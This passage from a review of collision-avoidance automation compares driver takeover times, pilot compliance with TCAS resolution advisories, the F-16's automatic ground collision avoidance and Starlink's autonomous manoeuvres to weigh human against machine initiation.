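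The losses were greatest when designs went from automation that analyses information to automation that chooses an action. Among the experiments that compared both kinds, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though that figure comes from six experiments at most. TCAS chooses the action when it issues a resolution advisory (RA). If the finding carries over to collision avoidance, much of the harm to the pilot's own judgement comes with the RA itself, and letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre may add less.

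Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect in licensed crews working through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The experiment varied how much of the work a computerised procedure system did. With more automation, the crews' awareness of the situation improved, and their handling of failures didn't get worse. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, so data from simple tasks can't predict performance in a control room.

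Wickens and colleagues replied that the procedure system never failed in this study. What failed was a valve in the plant, and the crews still had a working aid while they dealt with it. More help from a working aid could easily improve their response. The critics also objected that:

- the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance in failures
- the awareness test asked which plant readings were important, and people can know that without knowing what the readings are
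- eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference
- the crews themselves reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased.

Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

In collision avoidance, the stuck valve corresponds to an aircraft on a collision course, and a failed procedure system would correspond to a TCAS unit that gives no alert. The control-room study is therefore some evidence that professionals can use a good aid without becoming less alert to the hazard it helps them with. It provides little evidence about what they do when the aid goes wrong. The NASA failure study tested that with professionals and found a long delay. The lumberjack effect probably extends to trained operators, but experiments on students can't show how large it is for them.

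One possible remedy is to keep a simpler aid running beside the more powerful one. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control, where the simpler aid highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. Having both aids could help people when the more powerful one failed and the highlighting still worked. If the highlighting failed too, they did worse at catching the failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. In TCAS, the traffic display and the RAs both depend on transponder replies, so a pilot can't rely on one to reveal a fault in the other.

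### How long drivers take to respond

Cars with partial automation steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road. With conditional automation, the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. In most experiments on taking over, researchers put a driver in a simulator, sound an alert or present a hazard, and measure the time until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

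*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), still the standard summary, compiled 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Comparisons within the same experiments show what makes drivers faster or slower.

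| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Alert by sound instead of only on a display | 1.41 seconds faster |

Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, partly because they use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position. The average response time therefore reflects both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to. In urgent situations, mostly those with no more than 8 seconds before a collision, the average fell to 2.25 seconds.

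Even that figure is probably too low for a driver who meets an emergency on an ordinary trip. In 92 of the 129 studies, participants went through more than one experimental condition, so many of their responses came after practice. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded.

Average takeover times also hide the slow responses that cause crashes. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12% higher than the median, which indicates that some drivers were much slower than the rest. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with that gap and a mean of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, half of drivers respond within 2 seconds, but one in 20 needs more than 4.4 seconds and one in 100 more than 6.1. This is a rough calculation, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their data to set safe time limits, because the driver who crashes may have been asleep.

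### Touching the controls and understanding the road

A driver can grab the wheel before knowing where to steer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers define "takeover time" in two ways. Some measure it until the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Others measure it until the driver first deliberately controls the car, usually taken to be a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way.

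The time drivers take to touch the controls varies little across situations, probably because it is close to a reflex. Liang and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the time to deliberate control, but a startled driver can reach their steering threshold of 2 degrees without having understood the situation. Zhang and colleagues mention experiments in which drivers under heavy mental load or with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

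*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2025) put 15 people through four emergency handovers in a driving simulator, which they operated from the console of a surgical robot. Over the four handovers, their takeover times didn't improve significantly, but they understood the situation better and had fewer collisions. The number of collisions was partially correlated with understanding, mainly in the last two handovers, but not with takeover time. The sample was small and the controls were unusual, and practice could have improved understanding and driving independently. But *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies of various tasks, also found a moderate link between awareness and performance.

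Drivers therefore need time after they take control as well as before. Experiments commonly give distracted drivers 7 seconds between the request to take over and the point where the automation reaches its limit, but Liang and colleagues cite work in which drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation with that much warning. They averaged the times that various researchers recommended and got 2.65 seconds to take over plus a further 6 seconds as a buffer, or 8.65 seconds in all. In one experiment they reviewed, which tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds, drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below the experiment's target.

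If the request comes much earlier, drivers may see no reason for it, treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues expect results to improve and then worsen as the time available grows. They give no figure for the best point, which depends on the driver and the traffic. The designers of TCAS face the same trade-off.

Some cars give the driver almost no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars that failed to stay in lane in certain conditions. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waits for such a request will usually be too late to keep the car from crossing the lane marking, though crossing it doesn't always lead to a crash.

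| | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Takeover request before the two test cars left their lane | about 0.5 |
| Average takeover time in urgent situations | 2.25 |
| Average takeover time plus the recommended buffer | 8.65 |
| Shortest usual TCAS warning before closest approach | 15 |

A pilot who takes five seconds to follow an RA still has most of the warning time left, but a car emergency may be over before an average driver has taken control. Operator initiation can therefore be a reasonable choice in an airliner and a poor one in a car whose driver has been reading, even if pilot and driver are equally alert at first. Handing control to the driver is useful only if it happens well before the emergency, and something other than the driver has to handle the last couple of seconds.

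### Takeovers on real roads

Drivers who supervise partial automation usually take over without being asked, because they see a problem or dislike what the car is doing. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 such takeovers from the ordinary trips of 364 drivers. About two-thirds came from cars with factory-fitted assistance, and the rest from cars using openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system. They excluded takeovers for turns, lane changes, red lights and similar reasons, which left 6,206 by drivers who were staying in lane or following another car.

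In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The danger often continued to grow afterwards. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after that moment than in the five seconds before it. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

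This doesn't show that the drivers did worse than the assistance would have done. People take over because a situation is deteriorating, and braking needs time to work. If s is the gap, c is the closing speed and b is how much harder the following car brakes than the one ahead, Wang and Zhou show that:

rate of change of time to collision = −1 + sb ÷ c²

Suppose a car is 25 metres behind another that holds its speed, and is closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2.5 seconds. Braking at 2 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision, but the time to collision rises immediately only if the driver brakes at more than 4 m/s². If the driver brakes at 3 m/s², the time to collision falls at first, yet the car still avoids the one ahead with about 8 metres to spare.

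Delay quickly uses up this margin. The next table shows how hard the same driver must brake, at a constant rate, after waiting for different lengths of time, again with the car ahead at a steady speed.

| Delay before braking starts | Gap remaining | Braking needed to avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 metres | 2.0 m/s² |
| 1 second | 15 metres | 3.3 m/s² |
| 1.5 seconds | 10 metres | 5.0 m/s² |
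| 2 seconds | 5 metres | 10 m/s² |
| 2.25 seconds | 2.5 metres | 20 m/s² |

A car on a dry road can brake at perhaps 8 to 10 m/s². A driver who is watching and brakes within a second avoids the crash by braking moderately, but a driver who takes the average time for an urgent takeover can't avoid it by braking.

Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 recorded safety-critical cases. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. The lowest time to collision after the takeover in those 323 cases had a median of 2.5 seconds, and it fell below 2 seconds in 40% of them.

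In about 30% of the rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible on video, but the car's recorded data was missing it, showed it late, or didn't match the video. Wang and Zhou can't tell whether the factory system made the same mistake, because they had no access to its internal data. If it did, an emergency brake that relied on the same data might have failed too, leaving the watching driver as the only protection. An attentive operator would then protect against threats the machine misses, which a faster machine response would not do.

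Wang and Zhou also examined what prompts drivers to take over. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to estimate how a person would have driven during each second of assisted driving. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car's closing speed, relative to the gap, was higher than the model estimated a person would allow. Adding this comparison improved predictions of takeovers only slightly, but the result suggests that drivers judge the automation partly against their own habits. If a car brakes later than its driver would, the driver might take over even when the car was going to stop in time.

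### When the driver can fight the machine

At higher speeds, when a collision is less than about two seconds away, swerving can avoid obstacles that braking can't. If the system swerves automatically, designers have to decide how it should respond to the driver's own steering. A startled driver may resist a correct swerve, but may also be the only one who can stop the system if it swerves by mistake.

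In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested this choice on 48 people in a driving simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 60 kilometres an hour, so participants could steer but not brake. Occasionally, a pedestrian, a deer or a vehicle moved into the lane and stopped, leaving about one second to avoid it. The automation then swerved left around the obstacle and returned to the lane.

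The researchers assigned 16 people to each of three designs. In the decoupled design, the car ignored the driver's steering during the swerve, although the driver could feel the wheel move. In the stiff design, the driver and the automation both turned the wheel, and the automation pushed hard. In the soft design, it pushed with about a third of that force for the same steering error, so the driver could overpower it more easily.

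Each person met eight obstacles with the automation working properly, for a total of 128 encounters per group. On the last drive, the automation failed without warning. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared, and for the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle. Only eight people per design therefore experienced each fault.

| What the automation did | Collisions, decoupled | Collisions, stiff | Collisions, soft |
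|---|---|---|---|
| Steered correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Did nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Steered into traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation was right, drivers with the soft design still steered into 23% of the obstacles that it would have avoided. The stiff design cut this to 5% because it was harder to resist. Some drivers in that group still overshot the edge of the road, perhaps because they resisted the wheel at first and then let go.

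When the automation swerved wrongly, the ranking reversed. Drivers of the decoupled car could do nothing, so all eight crashed. With the stiff design, surprised drivers had only a second to override the motor, and seven of eight crashed. They said they recognised the mistake but couldn't overpower the motor in time. With the soft design, five of eight avoided the crash, and the difference from each of the other designs was statistically significant.

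The results are weaker for automation that did nothing. Some drivers in the decoupled group said they had relied on the automation, and they reacted very late or not at all. That fits the lumberjack effect, but the differences between the groups weren't significant (p = 0.147) and could have arisen by chance in samples of eight. The researchers had also told every driver that the automation would always step in, which encourages people to wait for it.

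The figures still allow a rough estimate of when each design is safer. Against real obstacles, the decoupled design has fewer collisions than the soft one unless the automation fails to act in more than about 31% of cases. Compared with the soft design, the decoupled design prevents 0.23 collisions for each obstacle the automation steers around correctly, but causes 0.63 more for each wrong swerve into traffic. The soft design is therefore safer if the automation swerves into traffic more than about once for every three obstacles it steers around correctly.

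This standard is harder for an automatic system to meet than it looks, because real emergencies are rare and the system could make a mistake on any kilometre. If, for illustration, a driver needs an emergency swerve once in 500,000 kilometres, the decoupled car is safer only if it swerves into traffic less than once in about 1.4 million kilometres. This break-even point is uncertain because the groups were small. Allowing only for chance in the soft group's three crashes, it could be anywhere from about one wrong swerve per correct one to one in four.

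Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest varying the stiffness, so that the wheel resists the driver strongly when the automation's confidence is high and gives way when it is low. This would help with faults the computer can detect, such as a camera obscured by fog. It wouldn't help if the computer detected a nonexistent obstacle with high confidence, because the wheel would then be stiff when the driver needed to override it.

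Cutting drivers off from the controls for a few seconds didn't make them slower to resume control. All three groups took a similar time to press the button once the car had returned to its lane and prompted them to take over.

### What simulators leave out

Zhang and colleagues note that participants in a simulator may feel less pressure to respond quickly because they can't get hurt, and only five of their 129 studies used a real car. Participants also know that researchers are watching and that something will probably happen, which should make them quicker. Because these biases work in opposite directions, response times from a simulator can't safely be treated as an upper or lower limit on response times on the road. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, less than half the average in the experiments. This doesn't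 prove that simulators exaggerate the delay, since drivers who are already watching the road will respond faster than participants who are looking at a phone.

Simulators reproduce boredom even less well. A driver may use lane-keeping assistance every day for years without seeing it make a serious mistake, while participants in the steering experiment met a fault within a two-hour session, on the last of ten drives. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings about the habits that partial automation produces as mixed, with some studies reporting that drivers looked away from the road much more and others contradicting them.

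Experiments are also too short to wait for rare failures. The steering experiment took 96 hours of participants' time. If an automatic system failed once in 10,000 hours of driving, researchers would need about a hundred experiments of that size to see one natural failure, so they have to stage failures far more often than they occur. Recordings of ordinary driving, such as Wang and Zhou's, capture real danger without staging. But each of their clips begins with a driver taking over, so they leave out inattentive drivers who never took over, some of whom appear only in accident reports.

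## What service records of aircraft and satellites show

Service records, unlike experiments, come from ordinary operations, in which nobody knew an emergency was coming. Airliner crews still start most escape manoeuvres themselves, whereas the computers on one company's satellites start thousands a week.

### How often crews follow their RAs

When TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), the aircraft's transponder reports it to radar stations on the ground. For EUROCONTROL, Michalski and Drozdowski collected 12 months of these reports from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. In more than nine million flight hours, crews received 1,256 first RAs in 1,084 encounters. They examined the 1,176 RAs that lasted at least 8 seconds, since shorter ones may end before the aircraft can respond. They couldn't score 144 of the 1,176 because the radar message doesn't include the vertical speed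 the crew had to stay below.

They scored the other 1,032 RAs in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the RA with the speed the RA requires. Method B counts an RA as followed if the aircraft has reached the vertical speed a standard pilot would have reached by then, within 300 feet per minute. Crews followed 38% of RAs according to Method A and 55% according to Method B. For airlines alone, the figures are 41% and 59%.

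Most of the gap comes from "Level Off" RAs, which tell the crew to stop climbing or descending and make up about two-thirds of the total. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute. A standard pilot reacts after five seconds and reduces the climb by about 1,450 feet per minute over the next three, so the aircraft is still climbing at 650. Method A scores this as flying in the opposite direction. Method B accepts a climb of up to about 950 feet per minute at that point, so it counts the RA as followed.

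Method A therefore classifies 315 Level Off RAs as flown in the opposite direction, compared with one under Method B. The first edition of the study used only Method A. FlightGlobal reported the study's finding that crews had flown a third of RAs the wrong way, and associations of pilots and controllers called the trend alarming. Most of those crews were probably levelling off late.

The table covers the 1,029 RAs that told crews to climb, descend or level off.

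| Response after 8 seconds | Climb or Descend, Method A | Climb or Descend, Method B | Level Off, Method A | Level Off, Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 24% | 31% | 43% | 63% |
| Too weak, or none | 61% | 62% | 11% | 32% |
| Opposite | 12% | 3% | 42% | under 1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

By either method, crews respond poorly to Climb and Descend RAs, which demand a more deliberate manoeuvre. Under Method B, which also separates weak responses from none, crews responded too weakly to 39% of these RAs and made no measurable response to 23%, compared with 4% for Level Off RAs. Crews in level flight responded least. Of the 38 that received a Climb or Descend RA, 24 made no measurable response within 8 seconds and only two followed it fully. They may have been reluctant to leave an altitude that a controller had assigned them.

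After 12 seconds, the two methods give almost the same result, at 55% and 54%. By then, many of the late crews had levelled off. Responses to Climb and Descend RAs did not improve in this way, and most crews kept responding as they had at 8 seconds, whether correctly, weakly or not at all. These figures cover only RAs that were still active. An RA ends when the danger has passed, so crews that respond well may be underrepresented in the later sample.

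The SESAR simulations assumed that 20% of crews ignore their RAs. In these results, airline crews did not respond to 15% of Climb and Descend RAs and did the opposite of what 3% required, which is close to that assumption. For Level Off RAs, the assumption is much too high. The benefit SESAR found from automating responses should therefore come mainly from the minority of RAs that require a climb or a descent.

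Weak responses are more common than missing ones, but they may matter less. SESAR's risk ratio barely changed when its engineers assumed typical pilot responses instead of perfect ones. The radar data include a small number of encounters in which two aircraft passed within one nautical mile and 1,000 feet of each other after a single Climb or Descend RA. By Method B, the average vertical separation was about 460 feet in the seven encounters where the crew followed the RA, 340 feet in the three with a weak response, 280 feet in the 26 with no response, and 100 feet in the two where the crew did the opposite.

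This pattern fits the idea that following an RA helps, but it doesn't prove it. A crew that climbs promptly may end up more than 1,000 feet from the other aircraft and so drop out of this sample. A crew that can see the other aircraft may also choose to ignore the RA and accept a closer pass. Michalski and Drozdowski say that measuring the effect on safety would require estimating how close the aircraft would have come without TCAS.

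### Differences between operators and aircraft

Airline crews followed their RAs more often than other crews did.

| Operator | RAs scored | Followed, Method A | Followed, Method B | No response, Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 763 | 41% | 59% | 6% |
| Cargo | 35 | 34% | 51% | 3% |
| Military and other | 46 | 33% | 41% | 30% |
| Business | 185 | 26% | 40% | 16% |

The cargo and military samples are small, but the gap between airlines and business aircraft is probably real. The two groups may differ in training, in the airports they use and in how often their pilots fly by hand, but the radar data don't show which of these differences explains the gap.

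Embraer regional jet crews had the highest compliance rate of any aircraft type, following 72% of RAs as measured by Method B, compared with 61% for the Airbus A320 family and 54% for the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900. The difference is partly due to the types of RA they received. Level Off RAs, which crews follow more often, made up 86% of the Embraers' total and 72% of the A320s'. With the Embraers' mix of RAs, the A320 family's rate would have been about 67%, closing more than half of the gap. Cessna business jet crews followed only 30% of their 57 RAs.

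Radar data are also imprecise. The tracking system updates every four seconds, so an RA may have begun a few seconds before radar recorded it. Some crews therefore had more time to respond than they were credited with in the scoring. Drozdowski and Michalski would have preferred recordings from the aircraft, but airlines typically don't share their own compliance studies.

Newer figures are hard to find for this reason. IATA, the airlines' trade association, has built Method B into a database where airlines pool their flight recordings, which also records whether the autopilot was on. But the section on mid-air collisions in IATA's *Annual Safety Report* for 2025 gives no compliance rate, either overall or for aircraft whose autopilots can fly an RA. For those aircraft, the best evidence is still Airbus's figure for how often crews keep the autopilot on.

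If compliance rates with and without the autopilot were published, a lower rate in hand flying wouldn't necessarily be due to the lack of automation. Pilots more often fly by hand near airports, where they also have more reasons to refuse an RA. Matching encounters by altitude and type of RA would make the comparison fairer.

### Flights with no RAs to follow

Some crews receive no RAs because TCAS is in TA-ONLY mode. Transponders report the mode to radar stations, and Michalski and Drozdowski checked these reports for 122,068 airline flights over 14 days. They counted only flights that spent at least five minutes in TA-ONLY mode above about 10,000 feet, which excluded brief, deliberate use of the mode during approaches to parallel runways.

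They found 696 such flights (0.6%), an average of about 50 a day. These flights spent 192 hours in the mode, about 17 minutes each, or less than 0.1% of all flight hours. On another 1,715 flights (1.4%), TCAS was broken, switched off or not installed.

The study attributes most of the TA-ONLY flights to crews who selected the wrong mode. Crews can easily miss the mistake because the display still shows nearby traffic, which it doesn't in standby mode. Of the 414 aircraft involved, 291 flew in TA-ONLY mode on only one of the 14 days, which is consistent with crew error. Three did so on ten days, which suggests a technical fault that crews didn't know about.

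Outages caused by broken equipment lasted longer. TCAS was out of service on 14 aircraft every day of the study, and on 126 aircraft for at least five days. European rules usually let an aircraft fly with broken TCAS for up to ten days, while Germany allows three.

These flights reduce the probability, in the coverage formula, that the system is on and able to act. That probability is about 98% if every affected flight counts as unprotected throughout, and higher if only the affected hours count. In this traffic, crews lose much more protection by responding weakly or not at all than by choosing the wrong mode, although the affected flights lose all RAs.

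The study can't be used to estimate the next probability in the formula, the chance that TCAS detects a threat, because every encounter in its compliance sample began with an RA. The sample therefore excludes any aircraft that passed dangerously close without a working transponder. Because an RA requires detection, counts of RAs can rise when detection improves. In Switzerland, reports of RAs have been more frequent since 2022. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, suggests that one reason may be that more aircraft have their transponders switched on, including in a zone where transponders have become compulsory.

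### Why pilots don't follow RAs

Radar records what an aircraft did but not why. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) reports an anonymous online survey of 3,800 pilots about the previous five years. About 36% had received at least one resolution advisory (RA). Of those who answered the next question, 15% had been involved in at least one RA that the crew couldn't follow or didn't follow precisely. EUROCONTROL estimated from the answers that crews fail to follow about 11% of RAs.

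That is much lower than the 45% that Method B scores as something other than "followed". This may be partly because pilots don't remember a late or weak response as a failure. If only missing and opposite responses count, the radar figure falls to 10%, almost the same as the survey's. Earlier estimates varied for similar reasons. Keyword searches of incident databases had put the rate at 1% to 4%, while data collected in 2011 put it at 35%, including 21 percentage points for crews who flew at an inappropriate vertical speed.

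The commonest reason pilots gave was that they had seen the other aircraft and decided to avoid it by eye.

| Reason for not following the RA | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Saw or were already avoiding the other aircraft | 45% |
| RA ended before the crew could respond | 15% |
| Too close to the ground | 11% |
| Didn't trust the RA | 5% |
| Controller's instructions contradicted it | 4% |

SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* estimates that about 38% of the failures might have had a legitimate reason, such as nearby terrain or an RA that ended almost at once. It doesn't count seeing the other aircraft as a legitimate reason.

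An incident that EUROCONTROL describes shows the danger of not following an RA. A business jet approaching an airport received a "Climb" RA because of a small Cessna. The crew had seen the Cessna and continued to descend, without realising that the Cessna was descending too. The two aircraft passed at the same height, about 0.2 nautical miles apart. If the jet had climbed, they would have been more than 250 feet apart vertically. The Cessna's pilot didn't see the jet until the last moment.

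The survey suggests that pilots refuse RAs mainly at low altitude. Below 3,000 feet, pilots hadn't followed about a third of the RAs they described, compared with about 7% above 20,000 feet. These figures are rough because the survey asked pilots about particular events, not every RA they had received. The radar study found no such pattern. By Method A, crews followed 25% of Climb and Descend RAs below 3,000 feet and 16% above 29,000 feet.

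The two findings are compatible if crews fail in different ways at different heights. Below 3,000 feet, crews flew opposite to 7 of 20 Climb and Descend RAs, as would happen if a crew continued its approach to land after a Climb RA. Above 29,000 feet, crews flew opposite to only 2 of 68, and most of the failures were weak or missing responses. Pilots would be more likely to remember deciding to keep descending than climbing too gently.

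An autopilot that flies the resolution advisory (RA) should help more with weak responses than with deliberate refusals. EUROCONTROL looked for measures a crew could rely on to limit the harm when it wasn't following an RA correctly, and found only the autopilot link.

Training could help with both kinds of failure. According to SKYbrary, pilots tended to react better in real encounters if their instructors hadn't warned them in training that an RA was coming. Pilots practised crossing climbs and descents only about 30% of the time, although these are among the RAs they find hardest to accept.

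### A fighter that pulls up by itself

The clearest service record of automatic initiation comes from a system that avoids the ground instead of other aircraft. Tight turns in a fighter can drain blood from the pilot's brain and cause a loss of consciousness, which leaves the pilot unable to respond to a warning. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research in which the pilot was incapacitated for a total of 28 seconds. An aircraft descending at 300 feet per second would lose 8,400 feet in that time.

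The US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s in 2014. Its computer repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover immediately, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. The system does not intervene while the path would clear the ground by more than a set margin. When the clearance is about to fall to that margin, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard.

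Waiting this long is deliberate. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground or fly close to it on purpose, and a system that interrupted them too early would disrupt their work and lose their trust. Altunkaya and Özkol describe a consensus that a recovery avoids being a nuisance if it is both "timely and aggressive". For a recovery to be timely, the closest approach to the ground must equal the safety margin:

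minimum over time of (aircraft height − terrain height) = safety margin

An avoidance maneuver is aggressive only if at least one control command stays at its permitted maximum until the aircraft reaches its closest point of approach. If the system pulls up gently, the pilot may conclude that the intervention was unnecessary, because a harder pull could have started later.

A simplified example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a fighter is flying at 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, so that it loses 125 metres of height each second. If it can bend its path upwards with an acceleration of 4 g, it follows an arc with a radius of about 1,590 metres and loses another 213 metres before it levels out:

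height lost = speed² ÷ acceleration × (1 − cos 30°)

The table adds a 50-metre safety margin and ignores the time needed to roll upright.

| Design | Height at which it must act | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recovery at 4 g | 263 metres | 2.1 seconds |
| Automatic recovery at 2 g | 477 metres | 3.8 seconds |
| Warning to a pilot who takes 2 seconds to react, then pulls 4 g | 513 metres | 4.1 seconds |

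A pilot who plans to pull up at 400 metres would never trigger the 4 g automatic system, but would trigger the other two designs on every such dive. Automatic initiation can therefore produce fewer nuisance activations than a warning. SESAR used the saved time in the same way when it delayed resolution advisories by three seconds.

However, a late recovery leaves little room for error. Here, a half-second delay loses about 62 metres, more than the entire safety margin. The system also depends on the accuracy of its terrain map and of the aircraft's estimated position. Altunkaya and Özkol add that many path-prediction methods need so much computing that designers simplify the model of the aircraft, which limits how well the prediction fits real flight. Their proposed control law, which does not predict the path, prevented a crash in 849 of 850 simulated dives, a result compatible with a true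 failure rate of up to about 0.7%.

### Overrides and recoveries the pilot must trigger

Auto GCAS must also "do no harm". The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or put it out of control, and the pilot must be able to intervene. In the F-16, the pilot can override it with a switch on the control stick. This management by exception suits the emergency well because the recovery goes ahead if the pilot is unconscious, while a pilot who is awake can stop a manoeuvre that would make things worse. But a confused pilot can also stop a recovery that was needed.

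The F-16 also has a pilot-activated recovery system for pilots who no longer know which way is up, for example in cloud or at night. The pilot operates a switch, and the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and brings the nose up. The pilot doesn't have to work out the right manoeuvre but does have to realise that something is wrong.

| Pilot's condition | Ground warning | Pilot-activated recovery | Auto GCAS |
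|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted, but able to fly | Helps if the pilot reacts in time | Helps only if the pilot notices the danger | Acts at the last moment |
| Disoriented and aware of it | Signals danger, but the pilot may pull the wrong way | Helps, even far above the ground | Acts only near the ground |
| Disoriented and unaware of it | May alert the pilot | Doesn't help unless the pilot notices | Acts at the last moment |
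| Unconscious | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Acts at the last moment |

The two recovery systems therefore complement each other. A disoriented pilot who presses the recovery button at 20,000 feet avoids the steep dive that Auto GCAS would otherwise have to correct just above the ground. Auto GCAS also protects pilots who can't press the button. If the button replaced it, those pilots would lose that protection, and a warning wouldn't help them either.

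By 2019, Auto GCAS had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft, according to figures that Altunkaya and Özkol cite, and later recoveries have raised the total. An earlier forecast was that the system would save nine pilots and 11 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life, so it nearly reached the forecast for pilots within about five years. Either the forecast was too cautious, or the count includes some pilots who would have recovered by themselves. The system's manufacturer began adding it to the F-35 in July 2019.

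The late trigger makes the second explanation less likely. In the worked example, a pilot who started a full-strength recovery 0.4 seconds after the system did would hit the ground. If the computer's data were right, almost any pilot who hadn't begun to pull up by then was about to crash. An RA is much weaker evidence that a crash was coming, because TCAS issues many RAs when both aircraft are about to level off safely.

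A list of saves is not enough to calculate Auto GCAS's success rate, which also depends on how many crashes the system should have prevented but didn't. These include crashes where it was switched off, where it lacked accurate data or where the pilot overrode it. Judging whether pilots are right to trust it would also require the number of needless activations per save.

### Satellites that decide for themselves

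Satellite operators often have days between a warning and the predicted closest approach, so reaction time isn't the main argument for automation. The US military tracks objects in orbit and warns operators about close passes. At many operators, engineers handle each case individually. They examine the warning, wait for better tracking data, contact the other satellite's operator and then decide whether to move. A common rule is to move if the probability of a collision exceeds about 1 in 10,000.

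SpaceX's Starlink satellites start avoidance manoeuvres automatically. The company sends them tracking data, and their onboard computers plan and carry out a manoeuvre if the probability of collision exceeds a preset threshold. SpaceX originally set the threshold at 1 in 100,000 and has since lowered it to about 3 in 10 million.

Case-by-case decisions can fail even when there is plenty of time, as happened in 2019. The European Space Agency (ESA) warned SpaceX that a Starlink satellite might hit ESA's weather satellite Aeolus. SpaceX's engineers saw an early estimate that put the probability of a collision at about 1 in 50,000, and decided not to act. The estimate later rose above 1 in 1,000, but a fault in the company's paging system kept the engineer on duty from seeing the new messages. ESA moved Aeolus instead.

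Large fleets make it even harder to decide on each manoeuvre individually. Suppose each satellite has ten close passes a year, with an average collision probability of 1 in 100,000 per pass. An operator who ignored them all could expect a collision once in 10,000 years with one satellite, but about every 15 months with 8,000. A large fleet must therefore manoeuvre at a much lower collision probability, which results in far more manoeuvres than engineers could discuss one by one.

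SpaceX reports its manoeuvres to the US Federal Communications Commission every six months.

| Six months ending | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 25,299 |
| May 2024 | 49,384 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | about 149,000 |

The last figure amounts to about one manoeuvre every two minutes. The fleet grew, and a lower threshold makes satellites manoeuvre for passes that would not previously have required it, so the sixfold increase doesn't mean that orbit became six times as dangerous in under three years.

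The number of manoeuvres also doesn't equal the number of collisions avoided. If every pass in the last six months of the table had only just reached the threshold of 3 in 10 million, the 149,000 manoeuvres would have prevented about 0.04 collisions on average. The true figure is higher because some passes were much riskier, but the manoeuvre count doesn't show how much higher. Once a satellite has moved, there is also no evidence of whether it would have been hit.

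Nearly all of these manoeuvres were unnecessary in the sense that no collision would have happened without them. A needless manoeuvre matters less for a satellite than for a car or an airliner, because a small change of orbit uses only a little propellant and doesn't startle anyone. By the inequality for deciding who should act, the machine should act even when a real threat is extremely unlikely, because the loss from a needless manoeuvre is so small compared with the loss from a collision.

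Frequent manoeuvres make it harder for other operators to predict where a satellite will be. An engineer might move one satellite to avoid a predicted collision while the other satellite's computer moves that satellite in the same direction. To prevent this, NASA and SpaceX agreed in 2021 that if a Starlink satellite and a NASA spacecraft are likely to pass too close, the Starlink satellite moves and the NASA spacecraft stays on its path.

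## What crash statistics of cars and robotaxis show

For years, manufacturers sold some cars with only a forward collision warning, which leaves the braking to the driver, and others that also had automatic emergency braking (AEB). Researchers can use police reports to compare how often each kind ran into the vehicle ahead, a comparison that aircraft and satellites don't offer.

### Warnings compared with automatic braking

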